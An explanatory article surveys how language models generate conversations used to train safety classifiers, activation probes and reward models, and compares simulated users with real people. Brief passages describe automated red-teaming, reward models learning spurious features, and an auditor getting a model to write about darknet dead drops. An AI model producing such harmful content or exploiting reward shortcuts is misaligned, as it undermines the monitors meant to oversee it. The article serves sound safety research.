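# Hidden biases in safety training data written by language models talking to each other

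## How language models write the data that trains safety classifiers and reward models

Companies that run chatbots rely on smaller, specialised models to keep the chatbot's behaviour within set limits. A safety classifier reads a conversation and scores whether it breaks a stated policy, such as a ban on helping with chemical weapons. An activation probe does a similar job with less computation. It is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text) instead of the text itself. A reward model gives a response a numerical score, which developers use to train another model or to pick the best of several answers.

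Safety classifiers and reward models learn from examples, and language models now write a large share of those examples, often including the human's part. In a model-to-model conversation, language models write both the user's turns and the assistant's. The model that writes the text is called the generator. Generators favor certain wording, rarely raise some subjects, and lean toward certain judgments about what is harmful. A model trained on their text may learn these tendencies too, though how often that happens and how much it matters vary considerably.

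### Why developers generate the conversations

The conversations that a safety system most needs to recognise are rare. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, 6.8% to 9.7% contain toxic user messages, depending on the detector. Toxicity covers rudeness, insults and threats, which are much more common than requests for help with a weapon. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) says that training data for probes is almost always synthetic, because labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts that developers most want to monitor. *GRAID* (Kazemi Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason for generating harmful text to train classifiers.

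Real conversations are also private, and labelling them costs money. Counselling is an extreme case. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes authentic counselling transcripts as sensitive, privacy-restricted and expensive to curate. The problem extends even to the harmless chats Anthropic needed to train its classifiers. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) collected these from outside contractors instead of using the company's production traffic.

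Generating data also lets developers choose which kinds of examples it includes. *YouthSafe* (2025) supplements real chats between young people and chatbots with 1,572 generated ones, so that every type of risk in its taxonomy has examples. For reward models, the attraction is volume. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) draws on 40 million preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, one marked as better), and 26 million of those went through a curation process that combines human supervision with model judges.

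### Early history

An early use of model-written safety data was automated red-teaming, in which one language model writes hostile prompts for another. Ethan Perez and colleagues did this in 2022, and developers can afterwards train the target model on the same prompts, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. In 2023 the Self-Instruct method expanded a small set of human-written instructions by repeatedly prompting a model. Because human preference labels were expensive, researchers also began to ask language models which of two answers was better and to train on those judgments, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts. By 2024 there were enough self-chat datasets for *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation* (2024) to treat conversations between two models with user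 profiles as a standard technique.

### A pipeline from policy to training set

In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) describe their whole pipeline in detail. They wanted tens of thousands of conversations about computer security, some of which a classifier should block.

The process began with a policy text listing what to block (phishing emails, ransomware, stalking) and what to allow (security courses, authorised penetration tests, advice on defence). A language model used this text to write the seeds: 10 one-sentence user personas and 200 scenarios, half to block and half to allow. Its instructions were to make each persona plausible on both sides, so that the persona alone would not reveal the label, to aim for variety, and to avoid grey areas.

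The generator then wrote the dialogues, each with a user request and an assistant reply. It was asked for 15 dialogues for every combination of persona, scenario and category (block or allow), at most 60,000 in total, and it produced 53,333. The user turns had to include typos and some ambiguity. Martin and Roger wanted a classifier that recognises harmful answers as well as harmful questions, so the assistant turns in the block category had to comply with the request. An ordinary chatbot would often refuse to write such text, so they used a helpful-only model, which its developers had trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones.

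Labeling takes almost no extra work, because the prompt for each dialogue already specifies whether it should be blocked or allowed. But generators do not always write what the prompt specifies. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) at Apple, in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, advise treating all such initial labels as weak. Martin and Roger had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, answer six yes-or-no questions about each dialogue, such as whether it involved deception or had a legitimate purpose, and compared the answers with the intended category. Filtering on these answers removed about one dialogue in eight and left 46,623 for training.

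Other developers vary the steps. *YouthSafe* uses one prompt to generate scenarios and another to generate whole dialogues, which average six turns. The *Constitutional Classifiers* pipeline, which also starts from a written policy, generates the queries before the replies. The prompt template in *UniGuard* (2026) includes style rules that the user should not simply announce a malicious intent and that the assistant should sound like a normal assistant, not a policy classifier. These rules suggest that generators otherwise tend to make both mistakes.

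Some of these choices limit what a classifier sees in training. Martin and Roger's prompts steer away from grey areas, and their filters remove refusals, so the training set has few borderline requests and no harmful requests that the assistant turns down, though real traffic has both.

### One script or two speakers

Martin and Roger's generator writes both sides of a dialogue. Alternatively, two models can take turns, one as the user and the other as the assistant. The model in the user role is called a simulated user, and it is instructed or trained to play the human. The assistant model has to respond to whatever the simulated user writes, whereas a single model writing both sides can plan the answer while writing the question.

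De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025), in *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, tried both methods on 100 summarised job histories. They then asked a judge model which of two resulting interviews looked less machine-written. With Llama 3.3 as both writer and judge, the turn-taking interviews won 81% of their comparisons and the single-script ones won 8%. Turn-taking used about six times as many tokens, because each new turn takes the whole history as input. I would treat the win rates with some caution, since the comparison included no real interviews and no human judges.

 

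Other evidence is less favourable to turn-by-turn generation. *Don't Stop the Multi-Party!* (2025) reports that, for written conversations among several people, neither generating turn by turn nor writing a single script was consistently better. *SPASM* (2026) proves that turn-by-turn generation can reproduce any distribution of dialogues that a single script can, by giving both speakers the same settings, but adds that this extra flexibility does not by itself imply better data.

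Gong and colleagues compared model-written chats with 1,300 real ones between people in distress and trained peer supporters. The help-seeker's sentiment never changed in 0.8% of the real chats, 43.7% of the chats written by two models taking turns, and 0.4% of those written by a single model. The single-model chats were close to the real ones on this measure, but their help-seekers first moved from negative to positive at a median of turn 16, compared with turn 6 in the real chats. Length explains some of this gap, since the single-model chats averaged 87 utterances, the two-model chats 46 and the real ones 30. Still, the two methods differ from real chats in different ways, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

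### How the three kinds of model learn

Training usually starts from a base model, an existing language model that supplies the general grasp of language. To make a safety classifier, Martin and Roger put the policy and the transcript into a prompt and ask for a single token, 1 for a violation or 0 for none. The score is the probability of 1 as a share of the two:

$$p = \frac{P(1)}{P(0)+P(1)}$$

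Training raises the probability of the correct token and ignores all the others, so the classifier learns whatever rule fits the examples, which may not be the rule in the prompt. After training a model on harm data, Martin and Roger changed the question to whether the user was French, and the model sometimes still answered yes when a request was harmful. Further training on ordinary instructions mostly fixed this.

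An activation probe leaves the language model as it is. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, ran conversations through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the activations at layer 31 of 80, which gives one long vector $a_i$ for each of the $S$ tokens. In the simplest design the probe averages these vectors, multiplies the average by a vector of learned weights $w$, and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

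$$p = \sigma\left(w \cdot \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} a_i + b\right)$$

Only $w$ and the constant $b$ change during training. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that using the chatbot's activations, which it computes anyway, takes about six orders of magnitude less computation than running a separate language-model monitor. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote their training data.

A reward model is typically a language model with an added layer that turns its final internal state into one number, $r(x,a)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $a$. It learns from preference pairs. The usual objective, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) sets out in full, rests on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It takes the probability that the winner $a_w$ beats the loser $a_l$ to be the sigmoid of the difference between their scores, and the loss for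 the pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,a_w) - r(x,a_l)\big)$$

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the winner leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a habit that adds the same amount to both cancels out. But the reward model can lower the loss by using any feature that regularly separates winners from losers, such as a bulleted list, whether or not that feature makes the answer better. When a language model picks the winners, its choices bring its own biases into the training data. One is self-preference, the tendency to score its own outputs above equally good ones by others.

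### The measures

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful conversation higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags. A classifier with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful conversations when false positives have to be rare. McKenzie and colleagues' preferred probe design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%. At those rates, a million conversations of which 1% are high-stakes would produce 4,300 correct flags and 9,900 false ones.

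Per-token cross-entropy is the average of $-\log P$ over the tokens of a text, where $P$ is the probability that a language model gave to each token before seeing it. Perplexity is $e$ raised to that average, so a perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Van Duijn and colleagues list perplexity as a standard filter for discarding incoherent synthetic text. Such a filter also favours text similar to what the model used to compute perplexity would write.

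Cosine similarity measures how close two texts are in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Developers use it to find near-duplicates that share few words.

### Shortcuts, coverage gaps and value leanings

A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in real use. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the samples relied too heavily on particular words. They switched to generating situations first and messages second, and used a classifier based only on word counts to find and remove samples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label. A broader shortcut is possible when the label depends on whether a sample is real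 or synthetic. A prompt in *Fence* (2026) instructs a model to treat real samples as safe and synthetic ones as harmful, and mentions unnatural coherence as a possible sign that a sample is synthetic. A classifier trained on data with that split could score well by recognising machine-written prose.

A coverage gap is a kind of conversation that occurs in real use but is missing from the training data. Human-written data also has gaps, and generated data can fill them. *Baszta* (2026), a project to build a Polish safety classifier, had plenty of existing text that stated opinions but little that instructed a chatbot to do something, which is the kind of text a deployed classifier receives. To help fill this gap, the project added 1,294 generated prompts, about 5% of the training set. How much a gap hurts depends on whether a model can learn the same thing from similar kinds of conversation,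 and Checkervarty finds that this varies widely between monitoring targets.

Gaps between real and generated chats are also easy to overstate. In Gong and colleagues' real chats, supporters disclose something about themselves in 11.9% of their turns, while the rate is no higher than 2.5% in any generated dataset. But those supporters were peers. In another of the datasets, which keeps the turns of real counsellors, the rate is 1.2%, so the generators may have imitated a professional quite well.

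A value leaning is a bias in judgements about which requests count as harmful, whose complaint is reasonable, or what a good answer looks like. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that generators over-represent majority views and cut out the rest, so a student model can end up with an exaggerated version of its teacher's social biases. This fault is harder to catch than the others. Testing on real conversations can expose a shortcut, but it will miss a leaning if a related model labels the test data. For example, GPT-4o both wrote McKenzie and colleagues' training data and labelled their evaluation data, so any quirk in how it classified "high-stakes" conversations would count as correct in both. McKenzie and colleagues also labelled subsets by hand and found high agreement, which makes a large distortion unlikely in their data.

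### A shortcut in numbers

Suppose that a generator likes a certain phrase, and that the phrase occurs in 60% of the harmful training dialogues and 5% of the harmless ones. A classifier that fits this data will treat the phrase as evidence of 0.60/0.05, or 12 to 1, in favour of harm. Now let it loose on traffic of which 1% is harmful, and assume that the developer has adjusted it for that rate. When the phrase appears, the estimated probability of harm becomes

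$$\frac{12 \times 0.01}{12 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.11$$

But if real people use the phrase equally often in harmful and harmless conversations, it isn't evidence either way. The right answer is then still 1%, and the classifier's estimate is eleven times too high.

The absence of the phrase is also misleading. In the training data, 95% of harmless conversations lack the phrase but only 40% of harmful ones do, so the estimated probability of harm for any conversation without it falls from 1% to about 0.4%. If the phrase occurs in 5% of real conversations of both kinds, this reduction is wrongly applied to 95% of the harmful ones.

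Tests on more dialogues from the same generator would not reveal the problem. A classifier that used only the phrase would have an AUROC of 0.78 on those dialogues and 0.5 on real traffic. An actual classifier can also use the rest of the text, and the phrase may add little where that text is enough to determine the label. The damage therefore depends on how much other, more reliable evidence the training data contains.

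## Simulated users compared with real ones

The user's half of a generated conversation is harder to get right than the assistant's, because developers train chatbots to be helpful, fluent and thorough, and real users may be none of those things. Researchers have tested how well models imitate users by giving people and simulated users the same tasks, or by having a model continue a real chat and comparing its next message with the person's. Most of these researchers wanted to know whether simulated users can replace people in tests of chatbots, but a model that plays the human in a safety dataset faces the same difficulty.

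### Customer-service tasks

τ-bench is a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline and retail requests, normally with a language model as the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, put people in the customer's role. They recruited 451 US residents, collected three human conversations for each of 165 tasks, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

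The customers GPT-4o simulated were wordier and more polite than real ones. Politeness markers such as "please" appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 15.3% of people's. Only 1.0% of its turns were three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. When the agent in one task asked for a name and ZIP code, the participant typed only those, while GPT-4o replied in full sentences and added that it didn't remember its order ID. The simulated conversation took three turns and the human one took eight.

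For each behaviour, Zhou and colleagues compare the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

A score of 100 means that simulated and real users show a behavior at equal rates. GPT-4o scores about 7 for short turns and 48 for politeness. An overall index from 0 to 100 combines averages of such scores with measures of how well the simulator reproduces the agent's success rate and people's ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on this index, while human participants compared with one another scored 92.7.

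The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to simulated customers supplying everything at once and going along with the agent's mistakes. They also report less accusatory language from simulators, but their evidence on frustration is weaker. On a subset of 50 tasks, words of emotion or frustration appeared in 1.3% of turns for both people and GPT-5-mini. A word list will miss curt repetition, such as one participant repeatedly typing "Wrong reservation", whereas GPT-4o apologised and proposed something else. Zhou and colleagues give examples of such moments but do not count them.

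*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a similar politeness gap with a wider range of people. Its participants came from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, in nine groups of about 40 (one had 22), and each completed four of 18 retail tasks. GPT-4o was the agent for both human and simulated customers, and it also played the simulated customers. Politeness markers appeared in 39.2% of simulated user turns and 19.9% of human ones, and questions appeared in 18.8% and 9.8%. Turn length hardly differed, at 13.4 words for the simulator and between 11.2 and 14.8 for the human groups. Simulated users were therefore more polite than real ones in both studies, but wordier only in the other one.

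The simulator matched some groups of people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for white Americans who speak mostly Standard American English and 20.3 for Black Americans who speak mostly African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 points for the Standard American English speakers and 18.9 for both the African American Vernacular English speakers and the Indian participants. Politeness cannot explain the difference between the two American groups, because they used politeness markers at almost the same rate (19.1% and 19.7%).

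Some of the gap comes from the study's design. Seshadri and colleagues defined difficulty by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer, so on tasks where it never succeeded, its success rate with real people could only be the same or higher. But every group faced the same tasks, so this doesn't explain the differences between groups.

### How judges recognise a simulated user

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, asked annotators directly which customer was real. They drew on chats between businesses and users of a mobile app, and built pairs from 500 of them, each with one real and one simulated conversation for the same user profile. When a general-purpose model played the customer, annotators found the real one more than 98% of the time. They also ticked reasons for judging a conversation simulated:

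| Reason | Gemini | Doubao-pro | Model fine-tuned on real chats | TRACER (fine-tuning plus reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No typos, fillers or other imperfections | 96.6% | 98.8% | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| Too much information at once | 87.2% | 78.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Too cooperative | 81.0% | 85.8% | 30.4% | 27.2% |
| Overly neat structure | 43.4% | 50.6% | 29.6% | 17.0% |
| Out of character | 38.4% | 46.2% | 9.6% | 1.4% |
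| Mechanical replies | 8.0% | 82.4% | 13.8% | 4.4% |
| Too polite | 0.4% | 14.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Politeness mattered little here, unlike in the τ-bench studies. The annotation guide told annotators to look for typos and all-in-one answers, so the percentages partly reflect those instructions.

Simulated users who sounded agreeable did not always do what was asked of them. In Chen and colleagues' test chats, 51.2% of real customers left their contact details. When language models played the customer, the rate was 79.7% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, 40.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

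How tidy simulated users' spelling is also varies by model. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real chats in 16 domains from the public collections WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They summarised what each person was trying to do and had seven simulators attempt the same thing, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. A grammar checker found an error rate of 9.2 for real users and 2.0 to 3.0 for the GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 simulators. GPT-5.2, told only to be "a human user", reached 9.9, but the checker only counts errors, so this rate doesn't show whether the model makes the same kinds of errors as people. All the prompted simulators wrote far more than people did, with 309 to 2,102 words per conversation compared with 150. They also gave more positive feedback and disclosed more about their invented relationships, pasts and plans.

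### Pushback against the assistant

A simulator could object as often as people do but at the wrong moments. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this on WildChat conversations, using assistant replies that took a clear stance on something the user had claimed. Of these replies, 868 challenged the user's position and 953 endorsed it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 assigned these labels without seeing what the user wrote next.

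Each simulator then received the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message, or indicated that the user would not reply. A judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, labelled every real and simulated message without being told its source. A message counted as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position.

Huang's measure, the stance gap, compares how much the two kinds of user change their behaviour:

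$$D = \big[P_{\text{sim}}(\text{pushback}\mid\text{challenge}) - P_{\text{sim}}(\text{pushback}\mid\text{endorsement})\big] - \big[P_{\text{real}}(\text{pushback}\mid\text{challenge}) - P_{\text{real}}(\text{pushback}\mid\text{endorsement})\big]$$

If a simulator objects more often than people do, by the same amount in both situations, its $D$ is zero. A negative $D$ means that the simulator reacts less than people do to whether the assistant disagrees.

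Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, which gives a $D$ of −0.12 (95% interval −0.17 to −0.08). The other simulators did better:

| Simulator | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −0.12 |
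| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −0.05 |

Sol, Sonnet and Opus adjusted to the assistant's stance about as much as people did, so the insensitivity is a fault of Luna and not of simulated users in general. The Claude figures come from only 200 conversations, and Haiku's result is compatible with both Luna's and people's. But Sol, Sonnet and Opus objected far more often than people did, whereas the simulated users in the customer-service studies were too cooperative. Those studies mostly used older models and a different kind of task.

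Luna's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. Luna pushed back 16.2% of the time when the assistant endorsed a claim that the judge model considered correct, and 58.1% of the time when the judge considered the claim incorrect. Real users pushed back 7.2% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. In one chat, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The real user restated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. In 20 such conversations, Luna corrected the user's own claim ten times, and no real user did.

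The stance gap is less certain than this. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages said that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."), compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. Huang did not count these as pushback, but in a sample of 40, about half insisted on the original request in different words. Counting 30% to 50% of these messages as pushback shrinks $D$ to between −0.08 and −0.05, and counting all of them removes the gap. Even then, Luna's reaction still depends on whether the assistant was correct. However, all the labels come from language models, and when Claude Opus 5.5 judged correctness on 150 challenges, real users also objected more often when the assistant was wrong than when it was right (27% against 14%, and 50% against 25% for Luna).

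### Models trained on real users' messages

One remedy is to train a model on the human side of real chats. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, UserLM, in *Flipping the Dialogue*, after finding that better assistants made worse simulated users. When UserLM played the user in coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The drop shows that UserLM is harder to work with, but not necessarily that it behaves more like a human.

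Liu and colleagues' comparison supports the claim of realism more directly. They measured how far each simulator's mix of feedback was from real users', on a scale where 0 means identical and 100 means no overlap. UserLM scored 6.7, and the prompted simulators scored 25.4 to 45.4. UserLM had an advantage because it had trained on WildChat, the source of some of the test chats. It also wrote too little, at 90 words per conversation, and used a much narrower vocabulary than people do. On Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, it scored 62.0 on the overall index, well below the best prompted models, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Training on open-ended chats evidently didn't prepare it to follow detailed role-play instructions.

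Chen and colleagues trained TRACER in two stages. First, a model learned to imitate 6,312 real customer chats. This fixed most of the wording, and annotators' accuracy at telling simulated customers from real ones fell to 61.8%, where guessing would give 50%. But it did not fix the customers' decisions: only 12.2% of simulated customers left their contact details, compared with 51.2% of real ones. In the second stage, the model held whole conversations with a fixed assistant and earned rewards when the customer's interest rose, fell and ended as it did in the matching real chat. After this stage, annotators were right 49.5% of the time, and 50.5% of simulated customers left their details.

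A simulator's faults can also affect a model trained on its conversations. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. They then had 283 people do writing tasks with pairs of assistants and choose the better response at each turn. The assistant trained against a model role-playing a user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained original, no better than chance. The one trained against a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat won 58.1%. On a benchmark of real requests, making the fine-tuned simulator larger produced a better assistant, but making the role-playing one larger did not help significantly.

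### Prompts, personas and profiles

Prompting takes fewer resources than training, but its results are mixed. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to use politeness markers at most once or twice per conversation, the average gap in success rates shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 for Indian participants, but grew by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the gap by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya.

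Zhou and colleagues tried to correct several faults at once by prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, still well above the human rate of 11%. Expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, moving further from the human rate of 6%, and emotional language became rarer instead of more common. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes ConvApparel, a Google dataset of 4,146 shopping conversations, in which a gap in realism remained even though the prompt told the simulator to quit if overly annoyed.

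Huang tried two fixes on Luna. Showing it real replies from similar situations brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but did not make it more sensitive to the assistant's stance. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, made the difference in its pushback between challenges and endorsements about as large as people's. But Luna still disputed challenges that it should have needed special knowledge to dispute, so it may just have been following the instruction about agreement.

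Detailed profiles have the best record among the prompting methods. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents. From each conversation they extracted a profile of the person's knowledge, preferences and style, and gave it to a simulator. In maths tutoring, the profiles reduced the simulator's average message from 89.5 words to 23.5, compared with 15.5 for people. The rank correlation between simulator-based and human ratings of the assistants rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. Grammar mistakes and sentence fragments remained hard to reproduce, and the method needs real conversations. When Liu and colleagues had a model invent a persona to suit each task, the simulators' self-disclosure moved further from that of real users.

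### Possible effects on safety data

None of these studies trained a safety classifier, though work on simulated children and bullies comes closer, so the effects on one have to be inferred. Much probably depends on where the harmless examples come from. If one simulator writes both the harmful and the harmless users, its tidy spelling appears in both and can't be used to tell them apart. If the harmful users are simulated and the harmless ones are real, a classifier could learn to treat tidy spelling as a sign of harm. In Zhou and colleagues' 50-task subset, dashes appeared in 59% of GPT-5-mini's turns and 1.7% of people's. In a mixed dataset with those rates, a harmful user's turn would be about 35 times as likely to contain a dash as a harmless user's.

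When simulators write the examples for both labels, gaps in coverage seem the more likely problem. The training data might include few harmful requests that are full of typos or spread over several three-word messages. Simulated customers tend to give all the details at once, which suggests that simulated wrongdoers would also state their purpose early, whereas a real person might reveal it slowly or hide it. The comparisons cannot confirm this, because they involve customers and ordinary chatbot users. Liu and colleagues took their WildChat conversations from the dataset's non-toxic subset.

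Frustration could cause either problem. If simulated users stay patient in harmless chats and lose their temper only when the prompt asks for a hostile user, a classifier could learn to treat anger as a sign of harm and flag customers who are merely annoyed. If they never lose their temper, the data will contain no angry conversations. Reactions to refusals may also be skewed. Users played by Luna would probably claim more often than real users that they had been misunderstood. None of Huang's simulators ever changed the subject, whereas 6% to 10% of real users did. Huang suspects that the prompt kept the simulators on topic. A dataset built the same way would have few conversations that turn to a harmful topic later.

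## How alike the conversations written by models are

The variety of a generated dataset depends on how its conversations compare with one another and with real ones. A developer could generate ten thousand dialogues from ten thousand different prompts and still get much the same conversation many times over. This could happen because the generator returns to its usual patterns as a dialogue goes on, or because every available generator responds similarly to a given prompt. Homogenization is the general term for this loss of variety, within one model or across several.

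### How debates between two models end

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty. The instructions gave one debater reasons to support a statement and the other reasons to oppose it. Each debate opened with a neutral remark about the topic, and most ran for 20 turns. In self-play, both debaters were copies of the same model, and in mixed play they were different models. Seven models took part, plus Claude Opus 4.5, which debated only itself, for ten turns.

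To compare the debates, Ko and Geiping represented each message by its embedding $e_i$, a vector of 384 numbers. Messages about zoos naturally resemble other messages about zoos, so they subtracted the average vector for the topic:

$$x_i = e_i - \bar{e}_{\text{topic}}$$

The rest depends mostly on the model, its role and the course of the conversation. In self-play, the models all started in about the same region of this space, then each moved towards its own region over the following turns. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like basins, after the states a physical system settles into.

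Their basin separation score compares the spread of a model's final messages with the distance to the nearest other model's. Let $W(A)$ be the average squared distance of model $A$'s final messages from their centre $\mu_A$, and $d^2(A,B)$ the average squared distance between a final message of $A$ and one of $B$. The score is

$$S(A)=\frac{\min_{B\neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 to mean that a model's region is separate from its neighbour's, but this is a mistake. The average squared distance between two sets of points always equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres:

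$$d^2(A,B)=W(A)+W(B)+\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2$$

The score therefore cannot fall below 1, and two models that behaved identically would score about 2.

The spreads that Ko and Geiping report allow a better test of whether the models differ. With only 20 topics, two identical models would have slightly different centres by chance. The squared distance between each model's centre and the nearest other centre is at least five times that expected by chance. So the models do end up in different places on average, but their regions overlap a great deal. Nemotron's centre is 0.34 from the nearest other centre, Gemini 2.5 Flash's, while Nemotron's own final messages typically lie 0.61 from their centre.

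Ko and Geiping also checked whether the regions came from the debate format or from luck. When they replaced the supporter and the opposer with two neutral "discussants", different models' conversations still drifted to different regions. When they repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, the conversations reached similar regions each time. Both checks are mainly visual comparisons of plotted trajectories.

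A model's debates can have a characteristic ending without becoming more alike. Between the first and last turns, the spread across topics fell by 40% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 37% for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Qwen 3.5, but it grew for the other five models. Longer dialogues may therefore increase or reduce a dataset's variety, depending on which model generates them.

### What happens when the two models differ

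Developers often use one model as the simulated user and another as the assistant. In Ko and Geiping's mixed debates, the two models' final messages were usually closer together than when each model debated itself. Across 17 pairings, the gap between the two models shrank by 23.6% on average. It shrank by 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and grew by 1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

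The partners did not move equally. If $s_A$ is where model $A$ ends in self-play and $m_{A|B}$ is where it ends with partner $B$, its pull towards the partner is

$$\alpha_{A|B}=\frac{(m_{A|B}-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means the model did not move towards its partner's usual ending, and 1 means it moved all the way. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average (0.27) and GPT-4.1 nano the highest (0.67), though GPT-4.1 nano's figure comes from a single pairing. The models also moved in directions unrelated to either partner's habits, by about 0.8 of the distance between the two self-play endings. Some of that is ordinary variation between runs, but a mixed conversation is not just a blend of two self-play conversations.

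A judge model then scored the messages for eight traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Haiku scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, while the next highest model scored 0.12, and Haiku's partners also began to do this more. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering. A simulated user may therefore pick up the assistant's habits over a long dialogue, which would make the user's turns even less like a person's.

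In mixed debates, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models also tended to drift from their assigned positions towards neutral, whichever side they started on, while Grok kept a strong position throughout. In debates between two copies of Nemotron, both told to disagree, the model scored 0.84 for agreement and 0.03 for rebuttal. If a prompt calls for a hostile or stubborn user, some generators may produce one who gives up the argument well before the end.

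### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known case of a conversation drifting in this way comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), which reports the company's tests of the model. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

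Safety datasets seldom contain aimless conversations between two chatbots, so automated tests that gave Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, are more relevant. About 13% of these interactions entered the same state within 50 turns. In one, an automated auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and the model began by writing about darknet nodes and dead drops and ended with Zen-like verse. Martin and Roger's pipeline initially labels short dialogues according to their prompts. A pipeline that did the same with long dialogues would label this whole transcript as harmful, including the verse, unless a later filter removed it.

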